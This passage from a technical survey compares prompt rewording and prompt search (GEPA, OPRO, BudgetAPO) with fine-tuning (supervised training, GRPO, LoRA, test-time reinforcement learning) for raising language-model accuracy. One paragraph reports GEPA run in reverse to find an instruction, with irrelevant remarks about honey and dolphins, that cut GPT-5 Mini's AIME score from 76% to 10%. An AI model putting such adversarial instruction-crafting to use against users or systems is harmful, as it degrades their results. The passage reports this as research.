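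On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 77.4% with a single reply to 88.2%. Keeping the cut but taking an ordinary majority vote over completions of the original question still gave 87.2%. Across the five benchmarks, paraphrase consistency beat that vote by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Cutting at a random token instead lowered the GSM8K score to 82.1%. The rewordings were therefore more useful for finding where the reasoning might go wrong than for choosing the final answer.

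Taking a majority vote over rewordings can also be less accurate than a single answer to the original question. In Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K tests, this happened with 12 of 13 models, by up to 3.3 points, possibly because the models had seen the original questions in training or because some rewordings were faulty. Good rewordings could plausibly gain 2 or 3 points over the same number of votes on the original wording, but that gain is not assured.

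### When a stronger model does the rewording

A stronger model can add its own knowledge when it rewords a prompt for a weaker one. It may replace an obscure name with a familiar one, add a definition, or state an assumption that the weaker model would have missed. The weaker model's accuracy then rises partly because of the stronger model's knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this by having the same model write the rewordings and answer them. In a separate test on 100 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU, they gave GPT-4's rewordings to GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B. Accuracy generally improved further, except for Llama-2 on MMLU. The test can't show whether GPT-4 wrote more clearly or supplied useful knowledge. But a strong rewriter is not always necessary. In PRomPTed, GPT-4 did as well with prompts rewritten by GPT-3.5 as with prompts it rewrote itself, and sometimes better.

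An evaluator who wants to know how much of a fine-tuning gain a fixed model can reproduce by itself should use that model's own rewordings. A developer who only wants correct answers can use any model as the rewriter, but if the rewriter is stronger than the original model, the developer should first check whether it would do better by answering the question directly.

### Rewordings that change the question

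Shi and colleagues print a sample of their rewordings that shows how easily the meaning can change. The original problem says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and asks for the total, which is 3. The prompt told the model not to change any quantities. Of the five rewordings it wrote:

- Two kept the problem intact, although one phrased it awkwardly.
- Two asked for one and a half times as much white as blue, which makes the total 5.
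- One asked for "slightly less than double" the amount of white, which has no exact answer.

A model that solved all of these correctly would give two votes to 3, two to 5 and one to something else. The rewriter would have caused the errors, but the test would count them as failures of reasoning.

A rewording can also make the question easier. "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and 1 bolt of white" has the same answer as the original, but the rewriter has already done the division. Automatic selection of the rewording instruction can favour such changes. Shi and colleagues chose their instruction by how much it raised the share of problems solved, and an instruction that led the rewriter to solve part of the problem would do well on that measure.

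Whether a change in wording matters depends on the question. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, notes that "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" can mean the same thing in context, but a person who dislikes chihuahuas may still love dogs. Software can catch some changes in meaning. Faghih and colleagues kept a pair of wordings only if one language model judged that both asked for the same information and a second model confirmed that each implied the other, but human checkers agreed with only 92% to 98% of the pairs that passed.

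Developers should check a random sample of the reworded questions by hand. One person can solve them without seeing the originals, and another can compare the answers with the answer key and look for rewordings that reveal steps of the solution. If a sample of 100 contains no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3%. A 3% rate is low enough for many uses, but it is about as large as the gains from voting over rewordings.

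### Searching for a better instruction

The methods so far reword one question at a time. A developer can instead improve the instruction that accompanies every question, which requires labelled questions but adds little cost per question once the search is over. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, is an early example:

1. Show a language model some questions with the desired outputs, and ask it for several instructions that could have produced those outputs.
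2. Run each instruction on labelled questions and score the results.
3. Keep the instruction with the best score, and repeat the process if the budget allows.

At each step, OPRO gives a language model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asks it to write a better one. It then scores the new instruction and adds it to the list. The model can tell from the scores which instructions worked, but not why the others failed.

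When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many prompts, the choice depends on luck as well as quality. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on its own set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or about 4.6 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 77%, which is 7 points above its true accuracy. With 100 such prompts, the average gap would be more than 11 points.

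Using the same 100 questions for every prompt reduces this excess, as it reduces the noise in a paired comparison, because an easy set then raises every score and favours none of the prompts. Suppose that every prompt always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 40% chance on each of the rest. On a shared set with 50 questions of each kind, only the harder half can separate the prompts. The standard error that matters falls to

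$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx3.5\text{ points},$$

and the winner's expected excess falls from 7 points to about 5. Some luck remains, so the developer still needs a separate test set.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, uses written criticism as well as scores. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. The method keeps a pool of prompts, breeds new ones from them and decides which to develop further by looking at each question separately:

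1. Split the labelled questions into a feedback set and a selection set. Put the starting prompt in the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool by the Pareto rule described below.
3. Run it on a small random batch from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, its scores and any explanation from the grader, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements.
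4. Show this record to a language model, ask it to work out what went wrong, and have it write a revised prompt. This is the mutation.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher than its parent, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

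If a system uses several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for answering, GEPA revises one of them per round.

The Pareto rule keeps prompts that do something better than the others, even if their average is low. For example, suppose the pool contains three prompts, scored on four questions:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
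| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

GEPA first lists the best prompts for each question: A and B tie on the first two, A is best on the third, and C is best on the fourth. It then removes B, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. A remains on three lists and C on one, so GEPA picks A to develop with probability three quarters and C with probability one quarter. A search that always picked the prompt with the best average would never pick C, even though C solves question 4.

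Pareto selection raised scores much more than two other selection rules in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. With Qwen3-8B on four tasks, the starting prompts averaged 48.8%. Always developing the best prompt raised the average to 54.9%, keeping the top four raised it to 54.0%, and Pareto selection raised it to 61.3%.

GEPA's prompts often contain specific rules. For example, one HotpotQA system searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds and then searches again. The starting prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version included an instruction that the new query should look for documents the first search had missed, not repeat the question. It also included an example in which the summary covers a small parish but the question asks about the population of the wider region.

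### Results against other prompt searches

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with three other prompt-search methods on GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and solved examples, so its prompts are usually not zero-shot. TextGrad and Trace, like GEPA, revise prompts using written feedback. The benchmarks included HoVer, which tests fact-checking; PUPA, which tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private details; and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

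| Prompt | HotpotQA | HoVer | PUPA | IFBench | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 38.0 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 53.0 |
| Trace | 60.3 | 46.0 | 74.2 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 60.7 | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | 62.3 | 47.7 | 85.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 63.8 | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
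| GEPA prompts developed on Qwen3-8B | 65.7 | 54.7 | 90.1 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.0 |

GEPA scored highest of the four searches on every task. On Qwen3-8B it raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 reached 47.8. GEPA also beat reinforcement learning on average. HotpotQA accounts for over two fifths of the total gain on GPT-4.1 Mini. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is weaker evidence because that test has only 30 problems.

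Another study found no gain on AIME. *p1* reports that GEPA improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct on IFBench but not on AIME, and explains the difference by comparing two sources of variation. If a search scores each prompt on $K$ questions with $M$ replies per question, the variance of the scores across prompts is approximately

$$\frac{\text{average of }p(1-p)}{KM}+\text{true variance between prompts},$$

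where $p$ is the chance that a reply is correct. The first part is sampling noise. On IFBench, the true differences between prompts were larger than the noise, so a search could tell good prompts from bad ones. On AIME, noise dominated.

Testing prompts on more questions reduces the noise in their scores, but on AIME it also reduced the true differences between prompts, because a prompt that helped on one problem tended to hurt on another. The researchers had more success training on just the two AIME problems where prompts' scores differed most. They needed many replies to each problem to identify these two. The resulting prompt also improved scores on other reasoning benchmarks. A better instruction can thus help with competition mathematics, but an ordinary search may fail to find it.

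### Small budgets

GEPA needs hundreds or thousands of model calls. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, it used 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task, mostly to score prompts on the selection set rather than to learn from mistakes.

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested prompt optimizers limited to 250 calls on five models and seven benchmarks. GEPA returned the starting prompt ("You are a helpful assistant.") unchanged in 86% of 105 runs. Its average score was 59.9%, compared with 59.0% for the starting prompt and 61.5% for OPRO.

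The main cause was that the tested version of GEPA first scores the starting prompt on as many as 300 questions, which could use up the call budget before the search found a better prompt. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, GEPA scored about 60% with up to 300 calls and 64.3% with 350, once the first scoring round fit within the budget on most tasks. Scoring prompts on fewer questions would probably avoid much of the problem, though it would make each choice between prompts noisier.

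Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper search, BudgetAPO. It scores the starting prompt on 16 questions to estimate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, then fixes a set of about

$$s=\left(\frac{\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2$$

questions, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. This aims for a standard error of 10 points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with a $\sigma$ of about 0.48, it used 23 questions. A language model sees up to three failures and writes two new prompts per round, and the search keeps a new prompt only if it scores higher on the same questions. BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% with 250 calls. When the researchers drew new questions each round instead, accuracy on one of the models fell by 1.4 points, which fits the advantage of shared questions.

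The lead disappears when calls are plentiful. On Gemma-4-31B, GEPA reached 71.9% with 1,000 calls, about the same as BudgetAPO's 71.6% with 250.

### Overfitting and transfer

A search can return a prompt that did well on the questions used in the search but does worse on new ones. Liu and colleagues found that 13% of BudgetAPO's rewrites and 27% of MIPROv2's scored more than a point below the starting prompt on held-out questions. The starting prompt should be included in the final test so the developer can go back to it if the rewrite does worse.

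Good prompts also tend to be specific to their task. BudgetAPO's prompts raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 7.1 points on the task they were written for, but lowered it by an average of 0.3 points on four others. Two instruction-following tasks were an exception, as prompts for one also helped on the other. This pattern would be expected if the gains come mainly from task rules, since a rule about search queries doesn't help with writing code.

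Transfer to another model can work better. GEPA took prompts that Qwen3-8B had developed for itself and tested them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. They raised the average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from optimizing prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Most of this gain came from HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA, where the prompts describe how the system should work. On the two mathematics tests and IFBench, the gains were only 1 to 3 points.

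Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, found that improvements from prompt optimization often failed to carry over to other benchmarks or models, including GPT-5.2. They examined almost 20,000 steps in which GEPA, TextGrad or MIPROv2 had revised a prompt, to see which kinds of edit were associated with higher or lower accuracy. In their main analysis, only two of 60 associations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, both on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Compared with other edits, those that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains about 6 points larger, and those that added redundant or irrelevant text with gains about 6 points smaller. The edits may not have caused these differences, because an optimizer tends to add certain kinds of text after a prompt has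 already failed.

Agrawal and colleagues have more direct evidence that irrelevant text can lower accuracy. They ran GEPA in reverse to find an instruction that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 while still describing the task correctly. The instruction it found included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. GPT-5 Mini could still do the mathematics, but most of its replies ended by copying the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of giving a number.

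## Fine-tuning the model for the task

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that correct answers become more likely under a plain prompt. A developer can train the model on example answers, or let it write its own and reward the correct ones. Developers can also use prompting and voting to produce the training data, so that the model keeps some of the accuracy these methods add when it later runs without them.

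### What training rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a target reply $y$ for each question $x$. Training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives every token of the target a high probability. At each step, software works out how the loss depends on each weight and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of these steps, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each one.

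A model fine-tuned on full solutions learns to write out its reasoning, while one fine-tuned only on final answers learns to answer directly. In the GSM8K experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, training on full solutions gave about four times the accuracy of training on final answers alone.

Full solutions are expensive to write by hand, so developers often get them from a stronger model. In *P2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write two solutions to each of 5,000 hard mathematics problems, discarded the solutions with wrong answers, and trained Qwen3-4B on the rest. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 50.1%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 54.8%.

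Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the final answer. The model writes several replies to each question, a program gives each reply a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the better replies more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply with the others to the same question. If reply $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

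where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. For four replies, the advantages are:

| Correct replies | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct reply | Advantage of a wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
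| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Training raises the probability of every token in a reply when the reply's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A rare success has a large advantage, so training reinforces it strongly. A lucky guess gets the same reinforcement as a sound derivation, because the reward depends only on the answer.

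One group of replies often serves for several updates, so GRPO limits how far they can go. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

to the objective, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, set out. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good reply gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behavior.

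The model learns nothing from the first and last rows of the table, since all the advantages are zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all four attempts 96% of the time, so hard problems are mostly wasted. Drawing more replies does not help much. When Lu and colleagues doubled the number of replies from 6 to 12, Qwen3-4B's average went from 54.8% to 54.7%.

Reinforcement learning also gives the model much less information than imitation does, because a reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit per reply, while every token of a target reply is informative. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same small set of weights both ways on three-digit addition. At equal accuracy, the weights trained by imitation held about three times as much information about the particular training examples. The researchers also planted random two-digit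 "secrets" in some training answers. Imitation stored 92% of the information in them. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets by chance and so got no reward for them. Developers should therefore use imitation to teach a model facts it doesn't know.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, because the software has to store several extra numbers for each weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this cost. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

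$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The developer chooses a small rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 16 LoRA trains only $16\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)$, or about 131,000. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W$, which leaves the model as fast as before, or keep $B$ and $A$ (the adapter) in a small separate file.

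For reinforcement learning, LoRA often matches full fine-tuning even at very low rank. When Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. This is because the rewards contain little information. About 10,000 problems with 32 replies per problem provide at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million weights. In Tan and colleagues' tests on two Qwen2.5 models, rank-1 adapters stored at least 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the Llama adapter can store about 6 million bits, almost 20 times as many as the rewards provide.

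Training a model to imitate examples can exceed an adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab found no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but low-rank adapters learned more slowly once the data exceeded their capacity. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found a limit on how many new facts an adapter can hold, and this limit rises with the adapter's rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises an earlier study on code and mathematics, which found that Llama-2-7B learned less with adapters of ranks 16 and 64 than with full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction data but not for continued training on large amounts of text.

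The settings matter too. Thinking Machines Lab got its best results with adapters on all layers. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with the same number of trainable weights. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate will favour one of them. Comparisons between versions of LoRA can be misleading for the same reason. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) retested nine proposed improvements to LoRA and found that all of them peaked within 1–2% of plain LoRA once each had a suitable learning rate. Of 64 earlier papers on such improvements, 46 had used a single fixed rate.

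A higher rank can even make training fail. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with GRPO, using the same learning rate at every rank.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% in the matching run and averaged 73.2% over three runs, so low-rank LoRA performed comparably. The collapse above rank 64 probably comes from the particular training recipe, because Thinking Machines Lab trained the same base model at rank 128 without trouble. But on logic puzzles, rank-8 LoRA scored only 11.8%, against 19.1% for full fine-tuning. That was a single run, but it shows that LoRA may not match full fine-tuning outside mathematics.

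When a study compares prompting with fine-tuning and uses LoRA for the fine-tuning, poorly chosen settings lower the fine-tuned model's score. Prompting then seems to close more of the gap than it does.

### Training on the tested task or on other tasks

Developers usually fine-tune a model on labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions. The model can then learn any skill the task requires, as well as the task's conventions, such as how to label borderline cases. A prompt can state many of these conventions if a person or a search procedure identifies them.

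Training on other tasks can also raise zero-shot accuracy. FLAN, the instruction-trained model that Wei, Bosma and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early and influential example that improved on types of task left out of its training. But in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, the same training lowered accuracy on held-out tasks. FLAN's developers suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

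Since today's chat models have already had such training, further fine-tuning mostly means training on the tested task or something close to it.

### Training on a prompted model's answers

If a long prompt makes a model more accurate, the developer can train the model to give the same answers without it. This is called prompt distillation or context distillation:

1. Add the helpful prompt $z$ to each question $x$, and sample replies from the model.
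2. If labels are available, discard the replies with wrong answers.
3. Delete the prompt, and train the model to give the remaining replies to the bare question.

The model generates each reply $\tilde y$ with the prompt $z$ in its context, so the reply has probability $\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,z)$ given the input $x$. Training then raises $\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)$, the probability of the same reply without the prompt. Users then get the benefit of the prompt without the model having to process it each time.

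Lu and colleagues used this idea to train on hard problems from which the model learns nothing under GRPO. Their method selects the problems that the model solves at most once in six attempts and uses GEPA to search for prompts that help with them. The model answers them with these prompts, but the update treats its replies as answers to the questions without the prompts. The update skips any token whose probability depends too heavily on the prompt, because training eventually collapsed without this filter.

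Qwen3-4B averaged 54.9% after ordinary GRPO and 63.0% after the combined method, with about the same number of generated replies. On AIME 2024, the scores were 35.6% and 55.3%. Qwen3-4B wrote the revised prompts itself, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model's knowledge. The study used only mathematical benchmarks and two Qwen3 models, so the result may not generalize. It does show that a prompt can improve a fine-tuned model's score by helping the model produce correct solutions to learn from.

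### Training for the same answer to every wording

Rewording a question often changes a model's answer, but developers can train models directly to be more consistent. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used a language model to write several paraphrases of each question and answer them. The model then chose the best answer to each paraphrase from a list that included the known correct one. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B became more than twice as consistent after training on the resulting question-answer pairs. A consistent model can still give the same wrong answer every time, but including the correct answer in each list guarded against that here.

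Consistency training can also work without labels. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to stop GPT-3.5 from inventing reasons for whatever answer the user suggested. They collected its reasoning on neutral questions, added a suggestion to each question, and trained the model to give the original reasoning anyway. Before training, a suggestion made the model choose a particular wrong answer on new tasks 23 percentage points more often than it did without one. After training, the effect was 3 points. Training on the same kind of reasoning with neutral questions reduced it only to 16 points, so most of the improvement came from pairing the reasoning with the misleading prompts.

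The training also reduced the effect of eight other misleading influences, such as a wrong worked example, by an average of 37%. These results measure resistance to misleading prompts. The training would raise ordinary zero-shot accuracy only where the wording of a question misleads the model.

Agreement across rewordings of a question can also serve as a reward. A method of this kind in Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Majority Voting* raised Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 47.6% to 52.5%, but rewarding agreement with a simple majority vote on the original questions raised it to 58.2%.

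### Test-time reinforcement learning

That majority-vote method comes from *TTRL* (2025), and it trains a model on the test questions without seeing their answers:

1. Sample many replies to each test question (64 is typical).
2. Take a majority vote, and treat the winner as the correct answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to replies that match the winner and 0 to the rest, and update the weights with GRPO.
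4. Repeat with the updated model, taking a new vote each time.

At first, training a model on the most common answer among its own replies mainly teaches it to give that answer in a single reply. If the most common answer is correct but appears in only 40% of replies, training makes it more frequent until a single reply is about as accurate as the original vote. The extra samples are then needed only during training, not every time the model answers.

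A trained model can also become more accurate than its own initial majority vote, but only if the majority answer changes from wrong to right on some questions. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) points out that a wrong label still produces many correct rewards when errors are scattered. Suppose 6 of 32 replies are correct, 8 agree on one wrong answer, and the other 18 all give different wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer shared by the 8, but the 18 scattered errors still correctly receive zero reward.

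Training on this question alone would still favour the popular wrong answer over the correct one. The improvement has to come from training on other questions, which changes the same weights. If the model learns from them to avoid a common mistake, the correct answer to this question may grow from 6 votes to 10 and overtake the wrong one. The next vote then gives the right label, and training on this question starts to help too.

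Mehrish and Vascon tested seven models on mathematics and science benchmarks and found that majority-vote training raised accuracy by 20.4 points on average. Some gains of this size probably reflect low starting scores. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 52.9% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. But Lu and colleagues, using different test settings, measured Qwen3-4B without this training at 82.8% on the same benchmark. From that starting point, the gain would be about 6 points instead of 36.

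### How wrong majorities reinforce themselves

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and four replies give 12, 12, 15 and 9. The vote picks 12, so the two replies with 12 get an advantage of +1 and the correct reply gets −1. The updated model will output 12 more often, which makes 12 more likely to win the next vote.

Sampling more replies cannot help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, note that a developer generally cannot detect such cases without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident correct one. *TRUER* (2026) describes one training run on MATH-500 in which wrong answers that received a reward made up 82% of the reward errors near the end.

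Lin and colleagues tracked three models' performance on individual problems through training. Across two benchmarks, 44.5% of the problems were ones the model could already solve and continued to solve. Performance got worse on another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Weaker models declined most. On MATH-500, performance got worse on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

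Yet Llama's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If more than half of the problems had gone from right to completely wrong, the average could not have ended above 46.2%. Many of the degraded problems must have lost only part of their accuracy, unless the count of degraded problems and the average accuracy come from different points in training. The count makes the method look worse for average accuracy than it is, but a user who relies on particular answers still has reason to worry.

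The damage happens early and rarely reverses. Among the Llama problems that ended badly, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. The winning answer often changed from one round to the next until a wrong answer took over.

Lin and colleagues use these changes as a warning sign that can be detected without labels. Their method reduces the rewards while the winning answer is unstable, gives some credit to common minority answers, and often skips questions where a once-disputed answer has become dominant. Llama averaged 29.2% over four benchmarks with this method, compared with 24.1% with the ordinary one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to check answers with outside software before counting the votes.

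Training on related questions with known answers is safer if such questions exist. *Learning on the Job* (2025) selects them automatically from a large collection. On most benchmarks, training Qwen3-8B on the selected questions worked better than majority-vote training. Doing both in sequence gave the best results in mathematics.

### Choices in practice

**Labels.** The experiments above used roughly 5,000 to 100,000 training questions. For reinforcement learning, the most useful questions are hard ones that the model sometimes gets right, since it learns nothing when every reply earns the same reward. Wrong labels do the most direct harm in imitation, because the model learns to copy them. In reinforcement learning, a wrong label usually has an effect only if the model produces that answer.

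Low-rank adapters partly protect against random labelling errors. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves that a rank-$r$ adapter on a $d\times k$ matrix cannot fit every possible set of labels when the number of examples is far above $r(d+k-r)$. This threshold is about 131,000 for the rank-16 example above, and most fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't cover consistent mistakes, which are as easy to learn as any other rule.

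**Answer format.** Lu and colleagues rewarded the model only if its answer was correct and inside a box. A rule like this teaches the format along with the task, so the developer should choose the format that the final software needs.

The exact wording of the training prompt can greatly affect how well the model does on tasks other than the one being trained. *Training Prompt Matters* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on one task with 21 wordings of the same instruction. Accuracy on that task hardly changed, but the effects on other tasks varied widely. In one experiment with Llama-2-7B, two similar requests to summarise an Amazon review changed the score on a previously learned task: one left it 65% below the score with the original wording, and the other 91% above. The best wordings tended to be those under which the model already gave the target replies a high probability.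 A developer can therefore compare the loss on the target replies under several wordings before training and use the wording with the lowest loss.

**When to stop.** The usual approach is to save the model at intervals, test each version on a development set and keep the best. Luck affects which version scores best, as it does with prompts, so the final score has to come from questions that weren't used to choose the version. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* notes that early claims that LoRA and other less resource-intensive methods match full fine-tuning often came from experiments that didn't do this. The stopping point matters even more when training without labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training on a model's own signals tends to succeed early and collapse later, but that small datasets prevent the collapse.

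### Signs that training has gone wrong

Fine-tuning may make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. The development score won't show this, so the developer should also test the model on a few unrelated tasks before and after training. LoRA tends to "learn less but forget less" than full fine-tuning, a phrase *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) quotes from earlier work. Developers also commonly mix in general data to limit forgetting. For example, half of Chua and colleagues' training examples were ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own replies.

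If test questions and their answers leak into the training data, the model can memorise them. Even a tiny adapter has room for this. An answer between 0 and 999 takes about 10 bits, so 500 answers take about 5,000, less than a thousandth of what a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold. A large drop in accuracy when the names and numbers in the questions change is a strong sign of leakage. Test-time reinforcement learning deliberately trains on the test questions, though without their answers, so its scores apply to those questions, and a claim about general ability needs testing on new ones.

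A model can also come to depend on its training prompt. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested each model on the trained task with the same wording it had seen in training, so their stable scores are weak evidence of how it would respond to a differently worded request. Varying the wording during training helps. When Chua and colleagues used a single version of the user's suggestion instead of many paraphrases, training reduced the other misleading influences by an average of 20% rather than 37%. Before release, a developer should test the fine-tuned model on several new wordings, including the bare question, and compare the results with its score under the training prompt.

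## Prompted and fine-tuned models compared

Direct comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning are rare, and their results conflict. In one study of Qwen3-8B, a prompt search produced about 40% as much gain as reinforcement learning. In another study of the same model, prompt search outperformed reinforcement learning. The amount of training probably accounts for much of the difference.

### What a fair comparison needs

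To isolate the effect of training, a comparison has to hold everything else equal:

- Both methods start from the same model. Otherwise the result mixes the method with the model's size and earlier training.
- Both methods learn from the same labelled questions.
- The final scores come from the same test questions, and nobody has used those questions to choose a prompt, a checkpoint or a learning rate.
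- The researchers put similar effort into each method. Trying 100 prompts against one untuned training run favours prompting.
- The report gives the cost of each answer, including any long prompt or extra samples.

The share of the gap closed, $R=(P-S)/(F-S)$, then relates the starting, prompted and fine-tuned scores. A share above 1 means that prompting did better than fine-tuning. The measure works only if fine-tuning gained a reasonable amount, because any error in the scores gets divided by that gain. If the three scores have independent standard errors $e_S$, $e_P$ and $e_F$, the standard error of the share is roughly

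$$\frac{\sqrt{e_P^2+R^2e_F^2+(1-R)^2e_S^2}}{F-S}.$$

Suppose prompting achieves 40% of the gain from fine-tuning, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. If fine-tuning gained 20 points, the standard error of the 40% share is about 12 percentage points. If it gained only 4, the standard error is about 62 percentage points, which makes the share almost uninformative. Using the same questions for all three scores usually reduces the error.

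### Prompt search recovers part of the gain

Tiwari and colleagues come closest to these conditions. They used Qwen3-8B with its built-in reasoning switched on, so every score below already includes the effect of written reasoning. The first task, CodeIO, is to predict what a Python function will return. The second, HoVer-hard, is to read a claim and a summary of an initial search, then write one more query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check the claim. The researchers searched for better prompts with GEPA, which learns from written criticism.

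| | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, original weights | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Searched prompt, original weights | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Original prompt, reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Searched prompt, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Prompts and weights optimised together | 43.7% | 22.9% |

On CodeIO, the prompt raised accuracy by 7.4 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 18.6, so the prompt's gain was about 40% as large. On HoVer-hard, the gains were 7.5 and 17.1 points, so the prompt's gain was about 44% as large.

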